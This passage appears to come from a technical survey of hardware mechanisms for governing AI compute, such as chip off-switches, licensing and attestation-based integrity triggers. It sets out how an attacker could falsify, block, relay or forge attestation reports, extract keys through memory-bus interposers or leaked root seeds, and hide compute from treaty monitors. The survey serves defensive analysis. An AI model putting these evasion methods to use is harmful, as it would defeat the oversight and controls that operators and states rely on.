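- Tamper sensors disable the chip permanently if someone interferes with it.
- A power supply of its own keeps these parts working when the machine is unplugged.

For the last layer, the memo includes a fail-closed option in which a powered circuit would keep the nanothermite from igniting, so a loss of power would destroy the chip. The memo's backers hoped to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

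The 2025 reports, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, are more cautious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that key parts of the original plan are probably technically and politically infeasible, at least in early versions. Under that plan, the chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. But many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check, and nobody could justify relying on the hardware to be flawless before it had been widely used. In the revised proposal, enforcement is optional, and a FlexHEG device might only produce signed evidence about its workload.

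If users switch enforcement on, the "guarantee processor" (formerly the "compliance processor") can block computations that break the rules. It can also stop the chip if the owner misses a firmware update, for example one due every three months. The tamper response is separate and self-contained, so that no one can set it off remotely.

Of these designs, the interlock comes closest to a hardware integrity trigger. A guarantee processor that received every program on its way into the GPU could hash it, compare the hash with a baseline, and block the program if the two didn't match. An interlock close to the GPU's memory can monitor the most, but has to keep up with more than twenty times as much traffic as one on the link to the wider network. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 over that link.

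Petrie and Aarne favour adapting the network card because outside companies could fit adapted cards to existing machines. This approach suits large training runs, which constantly send data between servers. A chatbot that fits on one server would send little through the card apart from prompts and answers. The card might be able to read the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so. Until that changes, an operator might have to choose between this kind of monitoring and the attestation that earlier sections describe.

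The existing FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power consumption in detail, which could help identify what the chip is doing. It does not show that an interlock can stop a modern GPU.

### The policy case

Most of the arguments for these mechanisms concern agreements between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals are doing the same. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, and think the chip layer could reveal the most about how a machine is used.

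*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prepare options that governments may never use, because new hardware takes too long to develop for governments to order it once a crisis has begun. These options include chips that run only with a valid licence. Rules requiring such hardware could also be narrow, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

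According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, states without trustworthy monitoring could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This requires no new chip, but it also ends every harmless use of the hardware. A more selective mechanism would let states exercise restraint while giving up much less.

These works support verification more strongly than remote shutdown. A state can use a signed record to learn that a rival has broken an agreement, without being able to turn off the rival's computers. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules. The literature also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Petrie is an author of the off-switch paper, both FlexHEG reports and O'Gara and colleagues' report, and Kulp helped write O'Gara and colleagues' report and Baker and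 colleagues' paper.

### Objections

The evidence that these mechanisms would work is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that today's AI chips already have much of the necessary functionality, but that nobody has proven hardware monitoring at scale. It adds that a well-resourced attacker might compromise some of the mechanisms and that careless implementation could threaten users' interests. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers can bypass chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress.

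A second objection is that a government able to stop every AI chip in a country could use that power against competitors or critics. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have significant potential for abuse. They propose requiring several major states to approve any rule, but admit that those who set the rules might not agree to limit their own power. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

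Sharing control works differently for orders and licences. If five states have to approve an order to stop, no single state can shut the chips down. With licences, the chips stop when approval is missing. If k of n key holders must sign each licence, the number who can stop the chips by refusing is:

n − k + 1

Requiring more of the five parties to sign protects against unauthorised use but makes an abusive shutdown easier, because fewer refusals are needed to stop the chips. The number falls from three when three signatures are required to one when all five are.

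Even a perfect design would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in October 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed.

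Hosted chatbots could run on older chips for even longer. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. An operator who wanted to avoid the new switches could keep serving an existing model on old hardware long after those chips had become too slow to train its successors.

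## How could an attacker silence or deceive the trigger?

Key servers, cloud functions and licensing authorities act on reports that something else produces. An attacker who can't break the chip can try to falsify the report, block it, or take over whatever acts on it. The table covers the chain from the kernel to the shutdown, assuming the chip and its keys work as designed.

| Link | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong | Main defence |
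|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring software | The kernel | False measurements look normal | Measuring from a higher privilege level |
| Baseline | An account that can approve software | Altered software is on the approved list | Vendor values that customers cannot change |
| Verifier | Its configuration, or a bug in its code | Bad evidence receives a PASS | Hashing the configuration and isolating the code |
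| Message | The network, the sending program or a connection's key | A FAIL never arrives, or a PASS comes from another machine | Time limits, counters, signatures and binding to the connection |
| Means of stopping | The account or service that performs the stop | A correct FAIL has no effect | Separate accounts and a second way to stop |

MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a companion to the draft by Spina and colleagues, covers most of these attacks. Its adversaries include a malicious operator at the cloud provider, another customer on the same hardware, an insider with valid credentials, an outside hacker and a compromised verification service. It assumes that nobody can physically attack the processor or forge its signatures. The annex explains why the defences should succeed, but MITRE leaves testing them on a working system to future work.

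### False measurements

A checking program inside a virtual machine usually depends on the kernel to read files, list processes and inspect memory. An intruder who controls the kernel can supply clean copies of whatever the program tries to read, so the program correctly hashes false data. Thomas and colleagues exploited this dependence in a successful attack in which dummy versions could replace the measuring tools.

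The verifier may be equally exposed. Spina and colleagues allow operators to run it in a container beside the chatbot or at a higher privilege level. In a container, it shares the chatbot's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel could change the verdict before the Publisher signs it, or use the signing key to sign a false one. The validator would accept the resulting PASS because it would be new, with a valid signature and the correct message number.

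AMD's processors support the safer arrangement through four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, inside a single confidential VM. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that these levels are separate from the usual division between kernel and applications. Level 0 starts with access to all the VM's memory, and the other levels have none until level 0 grants it. The hardware enforces these permissions on every memory access. If the chatbot and its kernel run at level 2 and the checker at level 0, an intruder with full control of the kernel still cannot alter the checker.

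Arm's TEE has no such levels inside a VM. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the checker in the Realm Management Monitor, trusted software that manages Arm's confidential VMs from outside. The checker can pause a VM and read its memory and processor registers without going through the VM's kernel. It finds the kernel's tables from a register that the processor maintains, so an attacker cannot misdirect it with a false memory map.

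The host remains a weakness because it relays the owner's scan requests. A malicious host could warn a rootkit that a scan was coming, and the rootkit could restore the kernel until the scan ended. To prevent this, RealmEye has a periodic mode in which the monitor sets the scan times. The host's routine calls to the monitor look the same whether or not a scan follows.

Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye against Diamorphine, a real rootkit, and detected a hidden process and an altered system-call table. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used only one rootkit and ran the test on Arm's software simulator instead of a physical chip. They exclude attacks on the monitor itself, and the host can still refuse to run the VM or to forward a request.

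Some intruders control only the application. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a system that protects measuring code running inside the application it measures. ARA uses a recent Arm feature that divides a program's memory into domains with different permissions. The measuring code can read the application's memory, but the application cannot read or change the measuring code and can call it only through a fixed entry point.

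ARA sets up these permissions before the application starts and removes any instruction in the application that could change them. It also intercepts system calls that could weaken the protection, such as requests to change memory permissions. Switching domains takes a single register update, which is much faster than switching to a separate process.

Joia Neto and colleagues used ARA to record the paths that eight programs took, much as WarpGuard does for GPU workloads. The programs ran about 30 to 55 times faster than when a separate process kept the record. On a physical Arm chip, a Python workload took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with the separate process. The researchers do not give times for the same programs without any recording, so the results do not show how much ARA would slow a chatbot.

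No commercial device has the Arm feature yet, so the researchers used an emulator and an existing chip on which another instruction replaced the permission change. Their prototype also handles only single-threaded applications, while an inference server runs many threads. More importantly, ARA depends on the kernel being uncompromised, so it would not stop the intruder in the opening example. A server would need something like RealmEye to check the kernel and something like ARA to check the application, but neither paper tests the two together.

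### Approving the wrong software

An insider does not need to falsify a measurement if they can add the altered software's hash to the list of approved values. Suppose an administrator at the chatbot company installs a kernel with a back door and adds its hash to the company's approved list. The machine still fails the integrity check under Spina and colleagues' rule, because the platform's vendor sets the approved values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, and a customer's list cannot override them. The verifier must be able to tell the vendor's values from the customer's, for example by requiring a different signing key for each.

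The rule gives the chatbot's own software less protection. The customer decides which application containers to approve, so the same administrator could approve a serving program that copies every prompt. MITRE generally treats the customer's policy as the correct source for application settings. A company could reduce the risk by requiring two people to sign each change. The rule also makes the vendor's signing key more valuable to an attacker, since whoever stole it could approve a bad kernel for every customer.

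An attacker could instead change the verifier's settings rather than the baseline, perhaps by switching off the kernel check. Spina and colleagues recommend hashing the verifier's loaded configuration, including its reference values and thresholds, and treating the hash as evidence, but operators can omit this step. It would also achieve little if only the verifier checked the hash, because an attacker who had altered the verifier's code could make it accept any value. A key server or another outside party would need its own copy of the expected hash.

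The evidence itself can carry an attack, because a verifier has to process data from machines that may be hostile. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each kind of TEE. These plug-ins run directly on the verifier and rely on large software libraries in which memory errors are common. A bug in one plug-in can compromise the verifier's judgements about every kind of machine.

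TrustMee runs the checking code in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can reach, and puts the code's hash in the signed result. The relying party can then reject results from code it does not recognise. This check is necessary because the machine under examination supplies or identifies the checking code, so a compromised machine could otherwise choose code that approves everything.

In tests by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, the sandbox added less than three milliseconds to checks of AMD evidence when the host accelerated the cryptography, and it performed about as well as existing software for two Intel TEEs. Approved checking code can still contain a mistake that makes it accept bad evidence. The design also assumes that attackers cannot take over the verifier's host or escape the sandbox.

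### Missing and repeated messages

The simplest attack on a message is to block it. MITRE acknowledges that cryptography cannot force a compromised Publisher to report a breach, so the draft needs a dead man's switch. The switch's time limit also covers a verification service that withholds or delays its approval. For that case, MITRE also suggests a fallback that checks the chip's certificates without the service.

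An attacker who wants the chatbot to keep running has to replace the missing message with a PASS. The validator checks message numbers, which should stop the attacker from simply replaying a recorded PASS. The attacker cannot renumber a recorded message because the Publisher's signature covers the number.

Restarts complicate this defence because they reset the counter. If the last message before a restart was number 5,000, an attacker could try to replay it after message 3 of the new session. Spina and colleagues therefore require the validator to stop trusting the old session and perform a full attestation again. The Publisher also gets a new signing key when it restarts, so the recorded message would have the wrong signature.

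Relying parties can also ask for the current status instead of waiting for the next message. The draft makes a nonce optional in these requests, and a relying party that leaves it out could accept a stored answer.

Spina and colleagues add a public log to catch a Publisher that sends false results. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected. If the log contains a FAIL but the validator received a PASS for the same check, the mismatch exposes the false message. This works only if the true verdict reaches the log without passing through the compromised Publisher, and if somebody compares the log with what the validator received. An intruder who controls the verifier could send the same false PASS to both the log and the validator.

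### A genuine report from another machine

A nonce does not stop an attacker who forwards it. *PRA-TLS* (2026) distinguishes this attack, called relay, from replay, which reuses old evidence. In a relay attack, compromised software sends the attestation request to a healthy machine and returns that machine's answer. The answer is new and correctly signed, and it describes approved software, but it comes from the healthy machine instead of the compromised one.

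Relaying can also expose users' messages without changing the chatbot. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attack in which a user's client connects to a machine the attacker can read. That machine copies the prompt, forwards it to the real chatbot and returns the real answer. Every integrity check on the chatbot's server passes because nobody has altered it, so the trigger never activates.

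The client's comparison of the connection's public key with the hash in the signed report should prevent this, since the attacker's machine should not have the matching private key. Gu and colleagues identify two combinations of resources that would defeat such a check:

- The attacker has the credentials needed to impersonate the service, and access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts and that lets the attacker recover the prompts.
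- The attacker has those credentials, an ordinary computer, and a copy of the private key that the report endorses.

Many designs use one long-lived key both to identify the service and to link the report to the connection. An attacker who steals that key has everything the second route requires. If all of a chatbot's servers shared the key, a server that failed its check could even present a healthy server's report, because the keys would match.

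An attacker who briefly compromises the kernel could steal a private key from ordinary memory. Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose how they protect the key, and consider it safer to store it where the kernel cannot reach it. They regard binding the report to the public key as sound because only the holder of the private key can complete the connection, but this reasoning fails once someone else has that key.

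Gu and colleagues reduce this risk with TLSLatch, which links the report to a temporary key that the server creates for each connection. An attacker who steals a long-lived key cannot use it to reproduce the temporary one. The client holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. In their tests, one-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing tool that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

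TLSLatch does not block the first route, because an attacker with an accepted TEE does not need to copy a key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes checking which organisation runs the machine as well as whether its chip is genuine. A client could then reject a genuine TEE run by an unknown operator, but it would depend on the accepted operator's physical security and on the body that confirms that operator's identity.

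### Binding the report to the connection

The timing of the check also matters. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. Some systems send the attestation report during the handshake, and others send it afterwards.

*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), an Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard, examines seven ways of linking a report to a connection during the handshake. They use nonces, the server's public key, a value calculated early in the handshake, or combinations of these. The draft checks them with ProVerif, a program for analysing security protocols mathematically, and finds all seven insecure. An attacker could make a client accept evidence from a different machine.

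*TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's response to the finding, reports that researchers found the weakness in its own system, as well as in Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Sardar (2026), one of those researchers, notes that the weakness now has a high-severity entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. In the version that uses the server's public key, the attack works only if the private key leaks or is available outside the attested machine.

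Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake. Spina and colleagues allow attestation during or after it, but require operators to disclose which they use and, if during, how they prevent relaying. Disclosure helps only if the people who write the client's policy understand it and reject the unsafe versions.

If a load balancer decrypts traffic before it reaches the TEE, the client's key comparison fails even when the binding is secure, because the client sees the load balancer's key while the report contains the server's. If the operator then removed the comparison, anyone who controlled the load balancer could read every prompt while the server kept producing valid reports.

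A load balancer that forwards encrypted traffic unopened preserves the binding, but it can't route requests by web address or inspect them for attacks. Spina and colleagues suggest a second layer of encryption for operators who need those features. The client and the TEE agree on an inner key, and the report contains a hash of that key instead. Gu and colleagues say Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service uses a similar inner layer. An operator could also attest the load balancer, but users would then have to trust it with their decrypted prompts.

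Forwarding traffic unopened does not prevent every replay. TLS allows a returning client to send data with its first message, before the new handshake is complete. An attacker who records that message may be able to resend it to another server in the same group. Spina and colleagues tell operators to disable this feature, or to reject the early data and require a full handshake.

### A correct verdict that stops nothing

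Even if every earlier defence works and a correct, signed FAIL reaches the validator within a minute, an attacker who controls the validator can ignore it. An attacker who controls the company's cloud account could remove the stop command from a function like Google Cloud's, change the key server's release policy, or restart the machine after it stops. MITRE assumes that the validator runs in a secure environment, so its analysis largely omits these attacks.

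The systems that issue credentials can fail similarly. SPIRE, which issues the short-lived SPIFFE certificates, does its own checks of where and how a program is running, but Spina and colleagues warn that these checks do not replace continuous attestation. If an operator forgot to connect certificate renewal to the integrity verdict, SPIRE could keep renewing a compromised server's certificate after a FAIL.

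A sensible precaution is to keep the shutdown system out of reach of the accounts that run the chatbot. The validator and key server could belong to a separate account with different administrators, and any change to their rules could require two approvals. A second, independent way to stop the machine also helps. For example, a cloud provider that wanted to keep the chatbot running could ignore a power-off command, but it could not force an outside key server to release more keys.

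If an attacker compromises the operator's accounts, users' clients still offer some protection. A client that checks the signed hardware report itself can refuse to send prompts, regardless of the validator's result. It cannot inspect the running kernel this way, because Spina and colleagues' design gives users only a summary of the software checks, so the client still depends on the verifier inside the TEE for those checks.

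An intruder might also try to regain access by repairing the kernel after a FAIL. The next measurement could then match the baseline even if the intruder had left behind something the checks do not cover. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing the failed machine instead of restoring trust in it. The replacement must pass a complete attestation and cannot inherit the old machine's access.

### Who checks the chip's signature

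A relying party also has to decide who may check the hardware evidence. Spina and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which they call trust anchor types.

| Type | Who checks the chip's evidence | Whom the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | The relying party, using the chip maker's certificates | The chip maker as a manufacturer |
| B: provider-mediated | A service that the cloud provider runs | The chip maker, and the provider as a verifier |
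| C: vendor-service-mediated | An online service that the chip maker runs | The chip maker as both a manufacturer and a verifier |

In the second and third arrangements, the service usually returns a signed token that confirms the evidence is valid. According to MITRE, a compromised or coerced service could approve evidence that should fail, issue a token for the wrong machine, or refuse to issue one. The relying party would then receive a false result, or none, even though the chip was working correctly.

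Spina and colleagues do not rank the three types, because customers face different threats. A company that already trusts its cloud provider may reasonably use the provider's service. If a user chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, that service defeats much of the purpose, because the provider would be vouching for its own machines. The draft therefore makes Type A the default for users' clients.

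Type C can add risk even though the relying party already trusts the chip maker. An online service has staff, software and signing keys that an attacker could target long after the chip leaves the factory. The service could also give a false answer about one customer's machine while answering everyone else correctly.

Type A avoids these services but leaves more work for the relying party, which has to process the evidence safely, keep its list of acceptable firmware current and check for revoked certificates. A mistake in any of these could let a bad machine pass. If a chatbot operator uses the chip maker's service only for the GPUs, a false approval from that service could hide outdated GPU firmware but could not change the result of the kernel check.

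## What if the hardware root of trust is broken?

Anyone who can forge a chip's signed evidence can make an altered machine pass the integrity check, so the shutdown would not trigger. In Spina and colleagues' design, the validator accepts a machine's verdicts because a hardware report has shown that approved software produces them inside a TEE. With a forged report, an attacker could run the chatbot on an unprotected computer and send a signed PASS every minute. These messages would satisfy the dead man's switch, and the key server would release the model's decryption key. Users' clients would also accept the forged report, including clients that check it themselves.

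The intruder in the opening example broke into the chatbot's virtual machine over the internet, so they probably could not do this. Most known attacks require physical access to the server or control of the host beneath the virtual machine, so the danger comes mainly from whoever owns or runs the hardware.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it over the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory chips. Three 2025 studies, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated this protection with an interposer, a small device placed between the memory and the rest of the server.

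*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a trade-off between memory size and security. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers could protect 512 megabytes of memory, while the server versions can protect a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel adopted simpler encryption that no longer detects altered or outdated data. The encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise when an encrypted value recurs, and these repetitions may be enough to reveal a cryptographic program's key.

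Battering RAM made one memory address lead to another, which gave the researchers access to protected data. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the device costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The attack works on Intel and AMD servers that use DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap only observed the memory of Intel servers with DDR4. Intel says attackers could use either method to target the keys that sign attestation reports.

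TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. They also had to modify the host's operating system, which takes more access than a visitor would have in a few minutes alone in the server room, though a dishonest operator would have enough.

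The researchers' most important result was extracting an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which means that the machine fully passed Intel's own checks. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without any TEE. The AMD result is narrower because they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, not the key that signs the chip's own reports. It still matters for a shutdown trigger because a Publisher inside the TEE also holds a signing key, and an attacker who extracted it could sign a PASS without forging a hardware report.

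### Why the GPU's report failed too

Chuang and colleagues ran workloads without TEE protection and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer alongside a forged Intel report, so they did not have to break the GPU's own signing key. A tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model both accepted the combination.

The relying party depends on the main processor's report to show which computer the GPU is attached to and what software is sending it work. Spina and colleagues recommend deriving the nonces for the processor's and GPU's reports from the same inputs, but this helps only while the processor's report is genuine. An attacker who can forge that report can also choose the inputs, and the distant GPU will sign whatever nonce it receives.

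NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also depend on the server's processor. Asad and Grunseid write that verification on their test server combines an Intel report with one from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of checks succeeds. A new GPU in a server with a vulnerable processor therefore inherits the processor's weakness.

### How Intel and AMD replied

Neither company disputes the findings. Both say that their TEEs were never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access. Intel cites its 2021 paper, which said that this type of memory encryption gives such attackers little resistance, and does not plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of software flaws. In its later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps that position and lists the affected platforms as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon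 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates cannot fix the attack, SecurityWeek reports. Intel told Chuang and colleagues much the same about the encryption in its current chips, and they expect memory-bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

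Fifth-generation Xeons and the main Xeon 6 line have an integrity mode that Intel says gives additional protection against redirected memory addresses, the method behind Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim that the mode protects against WireTap or TEE.fail, which read memory without redirecting addresses.

Other hardware has similar problems. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary program and used redirected addresses to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone, an older Arm TEE. They did not demonstrate the attack on the server TEEs that AI services use.

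### Repairing a firmware flaw

Chip makers can recover from many flaws by updating the firmware and giving verifiers a way to recognise the update. AMD does this by tying the key that signs attestation reports to the firmware's security version, a number that rises when an update fixes a serious flaw.

Each chip contains a secret root seed. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly before giving the result to the firmware, and older firmware receives a value that has gone through more hashes. For one layer of firmware, leaving out a final step that keeps the layers separate, the number is:

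hashes = 255 − security version

Suppose instead that the highest possible version is 4, the root seed is 10, and the hash of x is the remainder when x² is divided by 97.

| Security version | Number of hashes | Value the firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 81 |

Version 3 can calculate version 2's value by squaring 3 to get 9. Version 2 would have to work backwards from 9 to find 3, which is easy with these small numbers but infeasible with a real hash. So an attacker who reinstalls flawed version 2 firmware and steals its secret can't sign as version 3, and a verifier that requires version 3 rejects the forgery.

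The verifier needs a minimum version to require. AMD (2026) lists these minimums beside the fixes in its May security bulletin. For one flaw in the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a minimum version of 29 for the relevant layer.

This system helped with *StackWarp* (2026), an attack in which software on the host changes where a program in an AMD confidential VM looks for its working data. AMD released updates that raised the security version, so verifiers can require them.

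Checking the security version number does not detect every fix. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on the small security processor that signs attestation reports. AMD considers this attack outside its threat model too, but it had released firmware mitigations for four EPYC series in late 2025. The Milan update did not raise the bootloader's security version, so a verifier that compares only that number cannot tell whether the fix is installed. AMD lists a separate platform-information bit for checking this.

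A TPM can also have firmware flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a timing leak in code published by the Trusted Computing Group. A local attacker with elevated privileges could use it to falsify TPM attestation keys. An intruder who already controlled the kernel might have those privileges, so this flaw is closer to the opening example than the memory-bus attacks are. AMD recommends a firmware update.

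### When the root seed leaks

Version checks depend on the root seed staying secret. In the toy example, anyone who learned that the seed was 10 could calculate the value for every version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the real seed from EPYC Milan processors using only software. To do this, an attacker must control the host and be able to replace its stored firmware, which server administrators can often do remotely.

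Two assumptions failed. The chip's permanent start-up code would still load old, vulnerable firmware, and the circuits that hold the seed were protected against reading but not adequately against changes. An attacker who has the seed can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one the machine has never run.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. This isn't very reassuring, because the start-up code cannot change after manufacture, so anyone who reinstalls the old firmware can still exploit the flaw. AMD's original response relied on version checks to expose the old firmware, and a stolen root seed defeats those checks.

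Shen and Qin suggest calculating the key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would produce the wrong key. That would make it harder to support several releases under one version number. They also recommend write protection for the seed's circuits, which requires new hardware.

| Weakness | Products named | What the attacker needs | State of repair |
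|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Physical access | No patch possible |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Intel Xeon from the third generation to Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Physical access, plus control of the host for TEE.fail | None planned |
| Leaked root seed | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its stored firmware | AMD sees no need for action |
| Code execution on AMD's security processor | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Physical access | Firmware mitigations available |
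| StackWarp | AMD processors with confidential VMs | Control of the host | Updates that raise the security version |

### Why updates and revocation may not be enough

The Intel machine in TEE.fail was already up to date, so requiring a newer version would not have exposed it. Even if an update gave the chip a new attestation key, its owner could extract that key the same way, because the memory encryption would be unchanged.

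A chip maker can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, after which verifiers should reject signatures made with that key. But the maker has no reason to revoke it if an attacker uses the key without being noticed. Even after a revocation, an owner with many servers can extract another key from a different server. Revoking the certificates of every vulnerable chip would stop the forgeries, but machines that haven't been tampered with would also fail their checks if they used those chips.

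Relying parties can instead accept only specific chips. If a relying party accepts any genuine chip, one stolen key from anywhere in the world is enough to fool it. If an attacker had the key of one random chip out of a million in use, a company that accepted only its own 100 chips would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting that key. Intel says platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved processors. But a list offers little protection if the dishonest party owns the chips on it.

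Recovery also has to cover the period before anyone noticed the break. If an attacker could have forged last month's reports, that month's PASS verdicts are unreliable. The operator should replace the credentials and keys that the suspect machine received, although encrypting the model under a new key will not retrieve a copy the attacker has already made. Users may need to treat old conversations as exposed.

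### Three kinds of owner

In practice, MITRE's threat model leaves physical attacks to whoever guards the building. Whether this is reasonable depends on who owns the machine.

| Owner | Who might attack the hardware | Value of a PASS |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider that the customer trusts physically | A rogue employee, or a hacker who controls the host | Useful evidence if the chip is patched and the machine is in the provider's building |
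| A hostile operator | The operator, with plenty of time | Weak evidence on vulnerable chips |
| A state bound by an agreement | State engineers, perhaps with the chip maker's help | Weak evidence without independent physical checks |

A company might trust a large provider to guard its data centres without trusting every administrator who can log in remotely. A chatbot in such a data centre can still benefit from an integrity trigger, since a remote intruder who rewrites the server's kernel has no interposer. But the company should avoid Milan processors for this purpose, because someone who controls the host can remotely extract the root seed from these chips.

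A hostile operator is a harder case. Many blockchain services, for example, let anyone add a machine from any location if its attestation passes. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could, undetected, extract secrets from one such service, BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month, and profit by acting early on customers' transactions. An AI company that rented GPUs from unknown suppliers would have a similar problem.

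Physical attacks seriously weaken an integrity trigger when the operator wants to hide a change, because the operator has access to the hardware. They weaken it little when the server is well guarded and the operator hasn't noticed the change.

One response is to verify the machine's location, so that a relying party can reject a genuine chip in an unknown building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this problem for confidential VMs. Location evidence helps customers who trust a particular data centre, but not if its owner is the attacker.

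### Are these assumptions suitable for AI governance?

States that agreed to limit AI development would need to check each other's data centres. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers whether TEEs could be used for these checks. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

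The case for using TEEs is largely practical. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already have designs in production that let users check how a service handles their data. An auditor could confirm in much the same way that a data centre was running approved software, without reading anyone's conversations. Cryptographic proofs don't rely on a TEE and could show that a particular model produced an answer, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve TEEs, so governments would not have to pay for all the work.

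A cloud customer worries about a dishonest administrator, but a treaty has to withstand a state that may have had access to the chips before monitoring began. Gloria Z considers key extraction through the memory bus relatively easy in that setting.

Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any software without attacking the chip or even having it. States would therefore have to trust the few companies that install and certify the keys, and any government that could pressure those companies. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers based in one country. Requiring keys from several parties would spread the trust. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacturing, so that nobody has to install a key.

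Honest reports could still be incomplete. A host can run an approved VM for the auditor and a second, secret one beside it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Hiding 1% of that capacity would allow 10²⁴ calculations, a limit from MIRI's proposed treaty, in:

10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

An integrity trigger on the approved VM would not react, because nothing in that VM would have changed. Auditors could compare the reported work with estimates based on the data centre's power use and network traffic, but Gloria Z says there is no settled way to make those estimates precise enough.

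Gloria Z concludes that TEEs are unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose today but that the security problems are fixable, and recommends open chip designs that outsiders can inspect. OpenTitan and Caliptra are two such projects. A fix seems more likely for firmware flaws than for memory encryption, because fixing the encryption requires new chips and most of Intel's and AMD's customers may be content with a guarded data centre. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from defending against the most extreme attackers. A treaty that began soon would have to work with processors that are already vulnerable.

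### Locks, seals, cameras and inspection

In an ordinary data centre, locked cages and cameras make it harder for an employee to attach a device to a server unseen. They are much less useful against the owner, who has the keys and controls the recordings. If the threat is a hostile operator or a state, somebody else would have to hold the footage and check the tamper seals.

The timing matters because an attacker who extracts the key can use it away from the server. They could remove the interposer and close the case, and an inspector who arrived a month later might find nothing unusual. A tamper-evident seal could reveal that someone had opened the case. But inspectors would have to apply it before the owner first received the machine, or at least before anyone relied on its key, and keep checking it for as long as the key was in use.

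Inspectors also can't examine every server every day. If a fraction f of the machines show signs of tampering and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

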